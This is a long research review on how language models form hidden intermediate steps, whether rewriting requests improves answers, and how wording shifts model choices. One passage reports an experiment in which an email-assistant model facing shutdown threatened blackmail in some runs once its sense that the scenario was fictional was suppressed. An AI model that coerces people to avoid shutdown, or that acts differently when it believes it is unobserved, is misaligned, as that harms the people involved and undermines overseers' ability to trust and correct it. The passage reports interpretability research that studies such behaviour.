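The researchers first blocked the model's attention to the five examples from a chosen layer onwards, so the model had to collect anything it needed from them in earlier layers. When the block started near the first layer, the model could not get the rule from them and failed. When it started near the last layer, the model answered "Slow". In between, the model often answered "slow", so it had picked up the rule about opposites but not the one about capitals. A model that picked up the combined rule all at once would go directly from failure to "Slow".

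Next, they tested whether the activations from the combined task contained each subtask in a reusable form. They averaged the activations at the final position over 100 prompts for the combined task. They then inserted that average into a prompt for one subtask, with no examples, and measured how much it helped:

strength = (accuracy with the insertion − accuracy without examples) / (accuracy with examples − accuracy without examples)

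Suppose a model gives the right opposite 10% of the time without examples and 90% of the time with them. A strength of 0.66 would mean that the inserted activations alone raised it to about 63%. The average in Llama-3.1-8B was indeed 0.66, but it hides a consistent split:

| Combined task | First subtask | Second subtask |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite, then capitalise | 0.92 | 0.24 |
| Capital city, then lower case | 0.88 | 0.49 |
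| Opposite, then translate into Spanish | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Last item, then capital city | 0.44 | 0.98 |
| Pick the adjective, then opposite | 0.38 | 0.94 |
| Last item, then first letter | 0.29 | 1.01 |

In every task, one subtask transferred almost completely (0.94 on average) and the other much less well (0.38). The subtask that transferred better came first in three tasks and second in the other three, so position does not explain the difference. Each score comes from the layer that worked best, so the scores are slightly inflated and don't show the order in which the model carried out the steps.

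To see which answer emerged first, the researchers used the logit lens to rank all possible tokens at each layer. For the intermediate and final answers separately, they averaged the reciprocal of the rank, so that first place counts as 1 and tenth place as 0.1. The intermediate answer's score peaked in the middle layers, and the final answer's score overtook it a few layers later.

This fits the idea that the model works in steps, though reading "slow" from a layer doesn't show that later layers used it. Some tasks also make the readout hard to interpret. For example, "Paris" and "paris" are closely related tokens, and "Paris" is the usual spelling, so it might appear before "paris" even if the model had settled on the lower-case answer from the start.

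All 15 tasks have two clearly distinct steps, and the models learn them from examples in the prompt. Ordinary requests are usually less clearly divided, so the researchers also took 69 prompts from TRACE, a collection of requests with several constraints. One prompt of this type asks for an introduction to Beijing in a particular file format, without opinions. They hid only the constraints, again from a chosen layer onwards, and had another model score the replies.

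In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, compliance with the requested format jumped when the constraints stayed visible through layers 17 to 20, while compliance with instructions about tone and required content rose gradually. So the model used different parts of the request at different layers. This doesn't show that it solved the request in parts, because there was no intermediate answer to look for.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

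Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied the internal workings of a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin", and the intermediate step linking the two cities is Texas.

Researchers trained a replacement model that imitates Haiku using 30 million features, which are components that each tend to respond to one recognisable concept. They then traced which features contributed to the answer when the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". A shortcut also led to "Austin" without going through Texas, so a model can use both an intermediate step and a shortcut to produce the same answer.

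A trace through an imitation is only a hypothesis about the original, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing activations in Haiku itself:

- Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left those for naming a capital almost unchanged. Haiku then named other state capitals.
- Suppressing the features for naming a capital led it to continue with something that wasn't a capital.
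- Replacing the Texas features with California features, taken from the same question about Oakland, changed the answer to "Sacramento".

The last result is the strongest evidence because Dallas was still in the prompt, and a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not by itself explain why the model named the capital of California. The replacement also worked with some places that aren't US states, although a few of these needed a stronger intervention.

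The Dallas case shows that a commercial model can break a question into parts without writing them down, but the study leaves unclear how common this is. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes.

### When the answer appears before the bridge

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Layer-Order Inversion* that longer questions often don't follow the sequence suggested by the work described so far, in which early layers find the bridge and later layers use it.

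Consider the capital of the country where the author of *Hamlet* was born. The bridges are Shakespeare and England, and the answer is London, which makes it a three-hop question. Liu and colleagues took questions with two, three and four hops that a model had answered correctly, and used Patchscopes to find the first layer at which each name became readable. They looked for the first bridge where the question names its subject (here *Hamlet*) and for the final answer at the question's last token. In Llama 3-8B, they found:

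| Hops | First bridge readable, average layer | Final answer readable, average layer | Questions where the answer came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.61 | 10.11 | 37.2% |
| 3 | 4.08 | 4.64 | 46.0% |
| 4 | 5.61 | 4.24 | 69.8% |

The last column covers only the 559 questions where both names were readable at some layer. The bridge still comes first on average in two-hop questions, which may be why earlier studies, most of them limited to two hops, found that order. But the order is reversed in more than a third of individual questions.

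The order matters because a layer can use only what earlier layers have produced. If Patchscopes can read London at layer 4 but Shakespeare only from layer 6, the model can't have used Shakespeare to get to London, unless Shakespeare was there earlier in a form that Patchscopes could not read.

That alternative is hard to rule out. Patchscopes is noisy in the early layers, where its output may mention a common country or city by chance. Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the outputs most similar to the question. For four-hop questions in Llama 3-8B, the answer had originally appeared an average of 1.4 layers before the first bridge. That gap shrank to 0.8 layers under one filter and 0.2 under another. In GPT-J, an older 6-billion-parameter model, the final answer appeared after the first bridge on average at every question length.

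Their explanation is that early layers retrieve many facts loosely associated with the words so far, possibly including the answer, and that attention in later layers selects those relevant to the question. The words *Hamlet*, "author" and "capital" might together be enough to suggest London. Liu and colleagues compare the early signal to intuition.

They also tested whether this signal influences the answer, by replacing activations with ones from a run with a scrambled subject. In GPT-J, changing the early layers at the end of the question did more damage than changing them at the subject. In Llama 3-8B, it did much less damage. So in the model with the clearest inversion, the early answer may be readable but have little influence on the final answer.

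Another experiment fits either explanation. *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of this research by Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), describes how Biran and colleagues corrected some failed two-hop answers by copying activations from later layers back into earlier ones. Biran and colleagues concluded that the model had found the bridge too late, with too few layers left for the next step. On Liu and colleagues' account, the copying strengthens the early recall of the answer.

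The inversion results are good evidence against the idea that models resolve hops in a fixed order, one per group of layers. They are weaker evidence against intermediate steps in general, because the bridges were often readable too. A model may look up the parts and also estimate the final answer directly, much as Haiku did with Dallas.

### Replacing the hidden step in newer models

In 2026, Anthropic researchers extended this kind of test to its Claude 4.5 models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens. The logit lens works poorly in earlier layers, whose activations do not yet have the form that the last layer uses. The Jacobian lens corrects for this, layer by layer:

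J_l = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_l

readout at layer l = softmax(W_U · norm(J_l · h_l))

h_l is the activation at layer l, and the derivative measures how much a small change in h_l changes the activations at the last layer. The researchers averaged this derivative over a thousand prompts and over the current and later positions in each text. W_U converts the result into a score for every token, and "norm" and "softmax" are rescaling steps. The readout is a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. If J_l leaves h_l unchanged, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

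For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in the middle layers included "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" component of the activations with the "ant" component, the answer changed from 8 to 6.

They repeated this on 50 two-hop questions, each time with a random replacement of the same type. The answer changed to fit the replacement in 54% of cases in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These rates give a better idea than single examples of how often such a step matters, although the researchers had chosen questions with a known bridge. When a replacement failed, the model may have used a shortcut, or the lens may have captured only part of what the model was using.

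The spider component may contain a little of "8", in which case replacing it would also insert some of the new answer. To check this, the researchers replaced the answer's component directly. Changing the bridge ("spider") took effect at earlier layers than changing the answer did, by a median of about 17 percent, as expected if the model uses the bridge before it has worked out the answer.

Models are less able to rely on memorised answers in arithmetic. Given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Opus 4.5 answers 49, and the lens shows 21, 42 and 49 ranking first in that order. Before that, all three numbers rise in the rankings together. This seems to partly fit both pictures, since several candidates appear early and the steps then settle in sequence. In a patching experiment, the layers where each number ranked first were also the ones that mattered for the calculation.

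A hidden step can also be a plan for a later word. When asked to complete a couplet beginning "The soldier marched into the night", the model had "fight" in its activations before it wrote the second line, which ended in "the coming fight". After the researchers replaced "fight" with "light" in the activations, the line ended in "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, so the model was using the planned ending to choose the words leading up to it. Lindsey and colleagues had found similar planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in about half of the poems they examined.

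### From a missing fact to a whole request

Finding "spider" in the activations reveals a fact the model supplied, but not what kind of task it took the request to be, which would count as a reframing. The Jacobian lens offers some evidence of this too, because its lists sometimes include words for the task itself. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting, the lists showed "arithmetic" and "math", then "nine", then "seven".

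A better test keeps the text the same and changes only the question before it. The researchers showed Sonnet 4.5 a passage that broke off where an adjective should come next. When the question asked for the next word, the model supplied an adjective, but "adjective" never appeared in the readouts for the passage. When the question asked what part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared in the model's activations at three points while it was still reading. What the model represents as it reads a text therefore depends partly on the task it has been given.

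A missing label in the lens readout is not evidence that the model failed to use something. In the next-word version, the lens showed no label for the passage's grammar, but the model clearly used the grammar, since it produced a suitable word.

A label can also appear in the readouts when the model's answer doesn't depend on it. Researchers gave the model eight passages whose language was obvious but unstated, and replaced the language in the activations with another, for instance Spanish with French. When asked, the model then named the language as French, and gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, even though "Spanish" had appeared in the readouts for this task as well as the other two.

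Two other experiments come closer to showing how a model interprets a whole request. In one, the hidden step is a judgement about what the situation calls for. The model saw a series of choices between A and B that ended in A, was told that the last outcome had made it "happy" or "sad", and had to choose again. The prompt mentioned both repeating and switching, but the model's activations represented whichever one suited the outcome much more strongly. Swapping the representations of repeating and switching changed the model's choice from repeating to switching, and vice versa.

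Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, describes the other case. Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that discovers an executive's affair and learns that he plans to shut the assistant down. Researchers designed the scenario to tempt models into blackmail, but the unmodified model never attempted it. Early in the prompt, before the model had written anything, its activations represented the words "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers suppressed these and related words, the model threatened blackmail in some runs.

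Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing a silent reframing. The facts in the prompt stayed the same, but the model's behaviour depended partly on whether its activations represented the situation as staged. However, the intervention removed "fictional" and "scenario", which could affect more than the model's estimate of whether it was in a test.

A list of words also leaves out how the words are related. Suppose the readout for the question about the 9:40 train contained "subtract", "late" and "risk". The model might be weighing the risk of missing the train, or it might have registered the risk and set it aside. To tell these apart, a researcher could suppress "risk" and see whether the recommended time moved from 9:05 towards 9:15. This test would work only for ideas that fit into a single token, because the basic version of the lens has no entry for longer phrases such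 as "margin of safety".

The components the lens identifies also account for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activations. They seem to matter more than that share suggests, since Anthropic reports that removing the most active ones reduced performance on multi-step reasoning almost to zero but left performance on simple recall and multiple-choice questions roughly unchanged. Still, a model could respond to some aspect of a request through the remaining variation, which this method would miss. Differences in activations between two wordings of the same question, discussed in a later section, present the same problem of interpretation.

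### Which requests models split internally

The evidence that models break a request into parts internally is strongest where researchers changed an intermediate step and got the answer that the change predicted. They have done this for two-hop factual questions, some choices between two stated options, rhyme planning, and short arithmetic, though the detailed evidence on arithmetic comes from one form of sum. For two-step word tasks taught by example, the evidence comes from blocking attention and transferring activations in small models. This is good evidence that the parts are separable, but weaker evidence that the model carries them out in order.

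In 2024 models, success at answering two-hop questions without writing out the steps depended heavily on the type of intermediate answer. A model that could find a university's country and then that country's anthem usually failed to find a person's birth year and then the winner of that year's Nobel Prize in Literature, despite knowing both facts.

A model's fixed number of layers also limits how many dependent steps it can complete without writing them down, because each step must happen in a later layer than the one it depends on. Pan and colleagues review theoretical and experimental work in which models with too few layers could not complete longer chains. In Liu and colleagues' data, when Llama 3-8B could recall every separate fact, it correctly answered 59% of two-hop questions but only 41% of three-hop and four-hop questions. Those figures include any correct answers it reached through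 shortcuts. Writing a step down avoids the limit because the model can then take it as input at the first layer.

Hidden steps are harder to study in everyday requests, such as planning a trip or advising someone on a difficult letter. These requests have no agreed list of parts, so a researcher doesn't know which intermediate answer to look for or what should happen after replacing it. Models may well split such requests silently, and the results on couplets and staged scenarios suggest that their hidden steps go beyond looking up facts. But no one can yet identify the parts of an open request inside a model, as researchers can with the intermediate answer "Texas".

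## Does it help to have a model rewrite or split the request first?

Having a model rewrite or split a request first can help, but less reliably than the largest published gains suggest. Early methods that asked a model to rephrase or split a question sometimes raised accuracy by tens of percentage points, mainly in older models. Later experiments found smaller gains, and some found losses when models rewrote requests without a good way to choose which ones to rewrite. Researchers or developers ask for these rewrites, unlike the echoes that reasoning models write unprompted.

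### Early prompting methods

Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) introduced least-to-most prompting in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*. The model first splits a problem into parts, after seeing examples of how to split other problems. It then solves the parts in order, and each new prompt includes the answers so far.

"Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models" includes results on SCAN, a test in which models translate commands such as "look thrice after jump" into lists of actions (JUMP LOOK LOOK LOOK). On the commands with the longest lists, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 got 99.7% right with least-to-most prompting, which shows the model how to split a command, and 16.2% right with ordinary chain-of-thought examples, which show only worked solutions.

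SCAN is close to an ideal case for decomposition, because its commands follow a small fixed grammar and eight examples in the prompt showed the model how to split them. On GSM8K, the grade-school word problems, the same model scored 63.2% with least-to-most prompting and 61.1% with chain-of-thought examples.

In *EchoPrompt*, Mekala, Razeghi and Singh (2023) compared models' answers with and without an instruction to restate the question: "Let's repeat the question and also think step by step." In one example, the model has to work out how much money Kelly has left if she starts with five quarters and two dimes and buys a 55-cent drink. Without the repetition, the model added up the coins but did not subtract the price of the drink, and answered 145 cents. With it, the model correctly answered 90.

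The effect of this method can depend on how its instruction is worded, even though the instruction is meant to make a model less dependent on the wording of a question. The method raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K from 75.1% to 82.6%. The same instruction lowered code-davinci-002's accuracy from 49.3% to 44.6%, but replacing "repeat" with "reiterate" raised it to 51.1%.

Re-reading is an even simpler method. In *Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Xu, Tao and colleagues (2023) put the question in the prompt twice, with "Read the question again:" before the second copy. When ChatGPT also reasoned step by step, its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 78.8% to 80.6%. Two copies usually worked best, and accuracy declined after two or three.

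In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, mentioned earlier, plain repetition on newer models won 47 of 70 comparisons with reasoning off and lost none.

### The "even month" problem

Mother Teresa was born in August, the eighth month, but when GPT-4 was asked whether she was born in an even month, it sometimes called August odd. When it explained its answer, it sometimes took "even month" to mean a month with an even number of days. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give this example in *Rephrase and Respond*, where they asked GPT-4 to rephrase and expand each question and then answer it in the same reply. One version of their instruction was "Reword and elaborate on the inquiry, then provide an answer."

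When GPT-4 rewrote the questions before answering, its accuracy on whether a birth month was even rose from 58.1% to 84.0%, and its average over ten tasks rose from 65.0% to 89.8%. Deng and colleagues attribute this to clearer questions. However, accuracy on whether a birth *year* was even also rose, from 57.1% to 89.5%, and "even year" is not ambiguous in the way "even month" is. Guessing would give about 50% on either task. Work on two-hop questions found that a model may be able to state someone's birth year and still fail to use it unless it writes the year down first. Asking for a longer reply gives the model room to do that, so some of the gain probably comes from writing out an intermediate step.

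The benefit was small where GPT-4 already did well. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, its accuracy rose from 84.1% to 85.5%. The weaker models GPT-3.5 and Vicuna gained less than GPT-4 overall, and did slightly worse on a task about sports. Deng and colleagues also tried a two-step version, in which one model rewrites the question and another receives the original and the rewrite. Because it has the original, the second model may be able to detect an error in the rewrite.

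A later study was less favourable to rephrasing. *SQuARE* (Fleischer, Berchansky and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on three sets of factual questions. Rephrase and Respond beat ordinary step-by-step prompting in only four of the nine comparisons.

SQuARE prompts the model to write and answer three questions of its own before answering the original. On HotpotQA, Llama 3.2 3B scored 31.5% with SQuARE and 26.5% with step-by-step prompting, a difference of 10 questions out of 200. GPT-4o gained 4.0 points on TriviaQA but nothing on HotpotQA (46.7% either way) or ASQA (31.7% against 31.9%).

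The extra questions a model generates don't have to be parts of the original. In one example, a user asks for the nationality of the anthropologists Alfred Gell and Edmund Leach. The model generates questions about what Gell studied and what positions Leach held. Neither question is about nationality, but the one about Gell describes him as British, which is half of the answer. This is closer to recalling background than to decomposing the request.

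### Rewriting inside commercial products

Some products rewrite a request before the main model receives it. OpenAI's documentation page *Deep research* describes how this works in ChatGPT's research feature, which searches many sources and writes a report. An intermediate model such as GPT-4.1 first asks the user about goals, preferences and constraints, then combines the request and the replies into a more detailed prompt for the research model. Developers who use the research models through OpenAI's API don't get these two steps unless they build them, so the model starts researching from whatever prompt they send.

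It helps if the model asks the user questions before rewriting a request, because otherwise it has to guess what matters to them. For example, someone who wants to know when to leave for a 9:40 train might say that missing it would be a disaster.

Image generators often guess what the user wants by rewriting the prompt. OpenAI's *Image generation* explains that a chat model, such as GPT-5.5, automatically revises the prompt, and that developers can read the revised version. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* describes a similar tool that adds detail and is on by default for several Imagen models. Google returns the rewritten prompt only when the original has fewer than 30 words. Microsoft's *prompt transformation* page says that rewriting is compulsory for the image model DALL-E 3, and that the same prompt may produce a different rewrite each time.

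The companies say these steps are there to improve the output, though that is a claim about their own products. It is plausible for pictures, because a request like "a dog on a beach" leaves the breed, the light and the weather open, and many choices would satisfy the user. Adding detail is riskier when the request has a right answer.

Rewriting a query can make search results worse. *Not All Queries Need Rewriting* (2026) had a language model rewrite queries from FiQA, a collection of financial questions. When told to keep all technical terms and add no constraints, the model harmed the search for 23.6% of queries. The figure rose to 42.4% when the model could "expand and clarify freely".

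In *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026), models rewrote patients' own accounts of their illness in a form closer to a clinical case, and average accuracy on medical questions rose by 2.2 points across eleven models. But the rewrites also added details that a clinical case would normally contain, and each clinically relevant addition lowered the chance of a correct answer by about 1 point. A twelfth model, Llama3-OpenBioLLM-8B, lost 37.9 points because it could not follow the instructions well enough to produce usable text.

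Additions can also help if they come from a good source. *Query Disambiguation via Answer-Free Context* (2026) tested questions rewritten using background material that left out the answer. Accuracy was 13.0 points higher on average than with the original questions. It was also 13.5 points higher than when the same material was attached to the original questions, so incorporating the material into the question mattered. But these rewrites can add new information, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of wording alone.

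### Rewriting a problem without changing it

In *Same Task, Different Statement*, Zhang and colleagues set out to measure the effect of wording alone. For a rewrite to be legal under their standard, introduced earlier, it must also keep the answer's type, precision and format the same. The rewriter receives the problem and its instructions but never the answer.

A language model, which the paper does not name, produced the rewrites in a separate step, and the models that solved the problems received the finished text. Those models might have done better or worse with their own rewrites.

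There were three kinds of rewrite. The robe problem (2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white) can illustrate them with invented versions:

| Kind of rewrite | What it does | What it might add or say |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | Lists the subgoals without solving them | "Find the amount of white fibre, then the total for both colours." |
| Typed reformulation | Presents the problem as another kind of task | "Plan a fibre order for one robe. How many bolts does the order need in total?" |
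| Concept reduction | Strips away detail to expose the structure | "blue = 2; white = blue ÷ 2; find blue + white" |

Concept reduction has three levels. The lightest removes unnecessary story details, the next spells out the quantities and how they relate, and the last moves towards symbols, as in the table. In one of the paper's logic problems, GPT-4o-mini wrongly classified an argument as valid when given the original wording. After a concept reduction set out the premises in symbols, the model identified the gap and correctly answered "invalid".

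Typed reformulation is the closest of the three to reframing, and it resembles turning a user's statement into a question, which researchers have tried as a way to reduce sycophancy. Typed reformulation is also the kind most likely to break the rules. Automatic checks, a review by GPT-4o and human spot checks screened the rewrites, and two people then independently judged 240 that had passed. They agreed on 95% of them, but that figure includes any rewrites both judged to break the rules, so it isn't the share that were valid.

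For the 80 typed reformulations, they agreed on 93.8%, and their kappa was 0.82. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

These figures imply a chance agreement of about 66%, which two people would reach if each rejected about 22% of the rewrites. Both must therefore have rejected the same 15 or so of the 80 rewrites. By the same calculation, both rejected about 2 of the 80 concept reductions. If the rejected rewrites stayed in the experiment, part of the effect of typed reformulation came from changing the task.

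### Why choosing afterwards looks so good

Zhang and colleagues drew both sets of 1,064 problems, one for analysis and one held back, from eight tests of mathematics, logic and programming. They tested eight models, two each from OpenAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta. Every model got the same instruction to reason step by step and answered each version once, with random variation in its output minimized.

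On the analysis problems, average accuracy with the original wording was 56.0%. Oracle selection raised it to 83.6%. For each problem, the oracle score is

score = max(original, rewrite 1, rewrite 2, ...)

where each version counts as 1 if the model answered it correctly and 0 if not. One correct answer is enough, however many versions failed.

Each problem had a decomposition, three concept reductions and at least one typed reformulation, which makes at least six versions including the original. If a model had a 50% chance of solving each version, independently of the others, it would solve at least one of six versions 98.4% of the time (1 − 0.5⁶), even though no wording was better than any other.

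Zhang and colleagues checked how much of the gain came from extra tries, using GPT-4o-mini:

| What GPT-4o-mini received | Problems with at least one correct answer |
|---|---|
| Original wording, one try | 43.7% |
| Original wording, three tries | 50.3% |
| Original wording, six tries | 54.8% |
| Original wording and five free paraphrases | 60.3% |
| Original wording and the structured rewrites | 76.0% |

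Extra tries alone added 11.1 points and paraphrases added 16.6, which leaves much of the 32.3-point gain from structured rewrites unexplained. The rewrites change what the model can solve, but that doesn't mean they are better than the original on average. An oracle score, which uses the best wording for each problem after the fact, rises with variety alone. Two wordings that each solve half of the problems score 50% together if they solve the same half and 100% if they solve opposite halves. Structured rewrites differ from the original more than paraphrases do, and might fail on different problems rather than fewer.

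GPT-4o-mini's starting score is also odd. With the original wording, the model scored 43.7% on the analysis problems and 58.5% on the held-out problems, a rise of 14.8 points. No other model's score rose by more than 7.2 points. A fault in the test, such as answers the grading software couldn't read, might have lowered the first score. A rewrite could fix such a fault where repeating the same wording might not.

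Giving the models each problem's single decomposition every time, which requires no hindsight, raised average accuracy from 56.0% to 60.5%. But more than half of that gain came from GPT-4o-mini. The other seven models gained 2.4 points on average, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 2.7.

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *Syntactic Blind Spots*, rephrased only the mathematics questions a model had got wrong, matching the sentence structure of questions it had got right. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters then answered 103 more GSM8K questions correctly, which they report as a rise from 75.4% to 83.3%. Accuracy could not have fallen, because they left the correctly answered questions unchanged. The result shows that rephrasing can fix some failures, but not that rephrasing every question would help.

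### Which rewrite suits which problem

Zhang and colleagues sorted the analysis problems into nine types, such as finding an item that meets some conditions (search) or choosing between given options (classification). The effect of a rewrite depended heavily on the type:

| Problem type | Rewrite | Change in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Decomposition | +8.7 |
| Search | Typed reformulation | −24.6 |
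| Classification | Decomposition | +16.7 |
| Classification | Typed reformulation | −23.6 |
| Explaining a fact | Concept reduction | +33.7 |
| Judging a cause | Concept reduction | +23.2 |
| Planning | Typed reformulation | +33.6 |
| Computation | Concept reduction | +6.8 |
| Computation | Typed reformulation | +6.0 |

Typed reformulation also worked best for optimisation, design and verification. The planning result rests on only 46 problems.

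These figures count only the best version of each kind of rewrite, so concept reduction had three chances per problem. This inflates its gains relative to decomposition. The losses are more convincing, because typed reformulation lost more than 20 points on search and classification even with this advantage.

The same kind of rewrite can help or harm a model's answer. In one case where it helped, GPT-4o-mini had to add a tuple (a fixed group of values) to a list in a programming task. It changed the existing list and failed the test. Given a typed reformulation about what the list should look like afterwards, it returned a new list and passed. The rewrite appears to have directed the model towards the output that the test checked.

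The question in the other case was how a typical person would judge the cause of something that happened at work. The rewrite turned this into a policy evaluation and added detail about the scenario. GPT-4o-mini had answered the original correctly, but after the rewrite it missed the clue about what would have happened otherwise. The added detail also seems to conflict with the rule against adding assumptions.

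### A rule fixed in advance

Zhang and colleagues based their selection rule on patterns in the analysis set and fixed it before testing. GPT-4o reads a problem, infers its type and looks up which rewrites worked best for that type. It keeps the original if its confidence is low, if the problem is already short and explicit, or if the recommended rewrite doesn't suit the problem. A filter then discards rewrites that appear illegal or poorly written.

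They compared this rule with two others on the held-out problems. In one, GPT-4o chose without the table. The other chose at random, with about as many problems, the same mix of rewrites, and the same filter.

| How the rewrite was chosen | Problems rewritten | Change on those problems, points | Accuracy on all 1,064 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original kept throughout | 0 | n/a | 61.7% |
| Selection rule | 199 | +11.0 | 63.8% |
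| GPT-4o, blind | 208 | −5.6 | 60.0% |
| Random draw | 193 | +0.8 | 61.4% |

The selection rule gained 2.0 points over the whole set before rounding, because it left more than four-fifths of the problems unchanged. Among problems the models had solved in the original wording, they got only 1.3% wrong under the rule, compared with 13.0% under blind selection.

The random draw is the better comparison for the table of preferences, because both use the same filter. The random draw gained almost nothing, which suggests that most of the table's gain came from the preferences rather than the filter. In blind selection, GPT-4o had information about the three kinds of rewrite but had to choose when to use them, and its choices made answers worse.

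The gain averaged 11.0 points but varied widely between models. Llama-3.1-8B gained 31.2 points on the rewritten problems and Llama-3.1-70B gained 17.1, while the other six averaged 6.6. GPT-5-mini gained 2.0 points, or about 4 of the 199 problems. Accuracy over the whole set rose by 3.0 points in logic, 0.5 in mathematics and almost nothing in programming.

Some of the whole-set scores for the two comparison methods are inconsistent with their scores on the rewritten problems. Blind selection lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 1.0 point on the fifth of problems that were rewritten, which should lower its overall score by about 0.2 points, but the reported drop is 6.7 points. Something other than the rewrites must have changed the result, so the changes on rewritten problems are the safer figures to use for those methods. The selection rule's figures are consistent.

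The rule's gains can't be compared directly with the oracle's 27.6 points, which were measured on the analysis problems. Both sets of problems come from the same eight tests, so nobody knows whether the preferences hold for other requests, such as legal questions or travel plans.

### Rewriting when a model's answers disagree

Disagreement between a model's answers can also indicate when to rewrite a problem. In *When to Vote, When to Rewrite*, Lin, Ji and colleagues (2026) have a model answer a mathematics problem twice and accept the answer if both attempts match. If they don't, the model tries twice more. If the new pair matches, they take the most common of the four answers. If it doesn't, the model rewrites the problem and answers the new version once.

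This procedure needs no answer key and no second model. Lin and colleagues limited every method to six outputs per problem, counting a rewrite as one output. Average accuracy over seven mathematics tests was:

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 61.3% | 60.4% | 60.4% |
| Six answers, most common wins | 68.9% | 68.0% | 66.2% |
| Rewrite every problem, then vote on five answers | 67.4% | 66.6% | 66.5% |
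| Rewrite only after repeated disagreement | 75.8% | 73.2% | 69.4% |

Rewriting every problem was no better than voting on the original wording, and it was slightly worse for the two Qwen3 models. Selective rewriting beat voting by an average of 3.2 to 6.9 points, but these averages give small tests as much weight as large ones. Qwen3-8B's rise from 50.0% to 66.7% on AIME24 amounts to 5 of 30 problems, though it also rose from 50.7% to 61.9% on OlympiadBench, a much larger test. On programming tasks, selective rewriting beat voting by only 1.4 points.

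Lin and colleagues also report that rewriting helps on hard problems and hurts on easy ones, but some of this is inevitable because they call a problem easy if the model solved it on a single try and hard if it failed. On another attempt, accuracy can only fall from 100% on the easy problems and rise from zero on the hard ones. The comparison with voting under the same limit is better evidence, because both methods get several attempts at every problem and neither depends on knowing which answers were right.

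## How far do answers change when only the wording changes?

Changing only the wording of a request can leave a model's answers almost unchanged or reverse most of them. The largest shifts come from choices with no correct answer and from questions the model must answer without writing out its reasoning. Emotional wording has changed answers very little when a written rule settles the case. Several of these experiments compare prompts that differ slightly in meaning, so some of what they measure isn't a framing effect.

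### Gains and losses

In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) gave models choices built like the disease problem. Each scenario puts 600 people, $600,000, 600 pieces of equipment or 600 hectares of forest at risk. The safe option saves a third of the total for certain, and the gamble saves all of it or none. In the outbreak scenario, the safe option is worded as "200 people are saved for certain" in the gain version and "400 people will die for certain" in the loss version.

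Each model answered each version 30 times. Before choosing, it could sometimes open up to two, three or four of seven information cards, on matters such as cost, timing and the worst case. The gap is the percentage of safe choices under gain wording minus the percentage under loss wording:

| Model | Safe choices, gain wording, no cards | Safe choices, loss wording, no cards | Gap, no cards | Gap, 2 cards | Gap, 4 cards |
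|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 44 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 36 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 17 | 7 |

All six models shifted in the same direction as people usually do. The cards reduced most of the gaps, but Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4o-mini still had gaps of 28 to 66 points whenever they were given cards.

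The smaller gap with cards does not show that more information protects a model from wording. Most of the details on the cards are reasons to avoid the gamble. Under gain wording the models already chose the safe option nearly every time, so a general push towards safety would show up almost entirely under loss wording, and would shrink the gap even if the model were as sensitive to wording as before. The no-card prompt also had one step, while the others had two.

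The researchers gave the same scenarios to 198 students. Those who opened at most one card chose the safe option in 69% of gain-worded decisions and 49% of loss-worded ones. But the students always saw the outbreak and fund scenarios first, and always in gain wording, so the difference (19 points before rounding) could partly reflect the topics or the order.

The two outbreak versions may not describe the same outcome. "200 people are saved" doesn't mention the other 400, so a reader could take it to mean at least 200. "400 people will die" is less open to a hopeful reading. With cards available, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o chose the safe option in 73% and 66% of runs when the prompt mentioned deaths, and in at least 96.7% of runs in every other scenario. Without the outbreak topic, their gaps between wordings with cards were 3 points or less. So nearly all of the remaining effect in these two models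 came from one sentence. That sentence also resembles the original disease problem, which the models may have seen in training.

Chandramouli and Gernand also wrote two paraphrases of each original scenario, keeping the numbers and the gain or loss wording. Without cards, a model's gap differed between versions by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. A single figure for how strongly a model responds to losses therefore depends a good deal on the researcher's exact wording.

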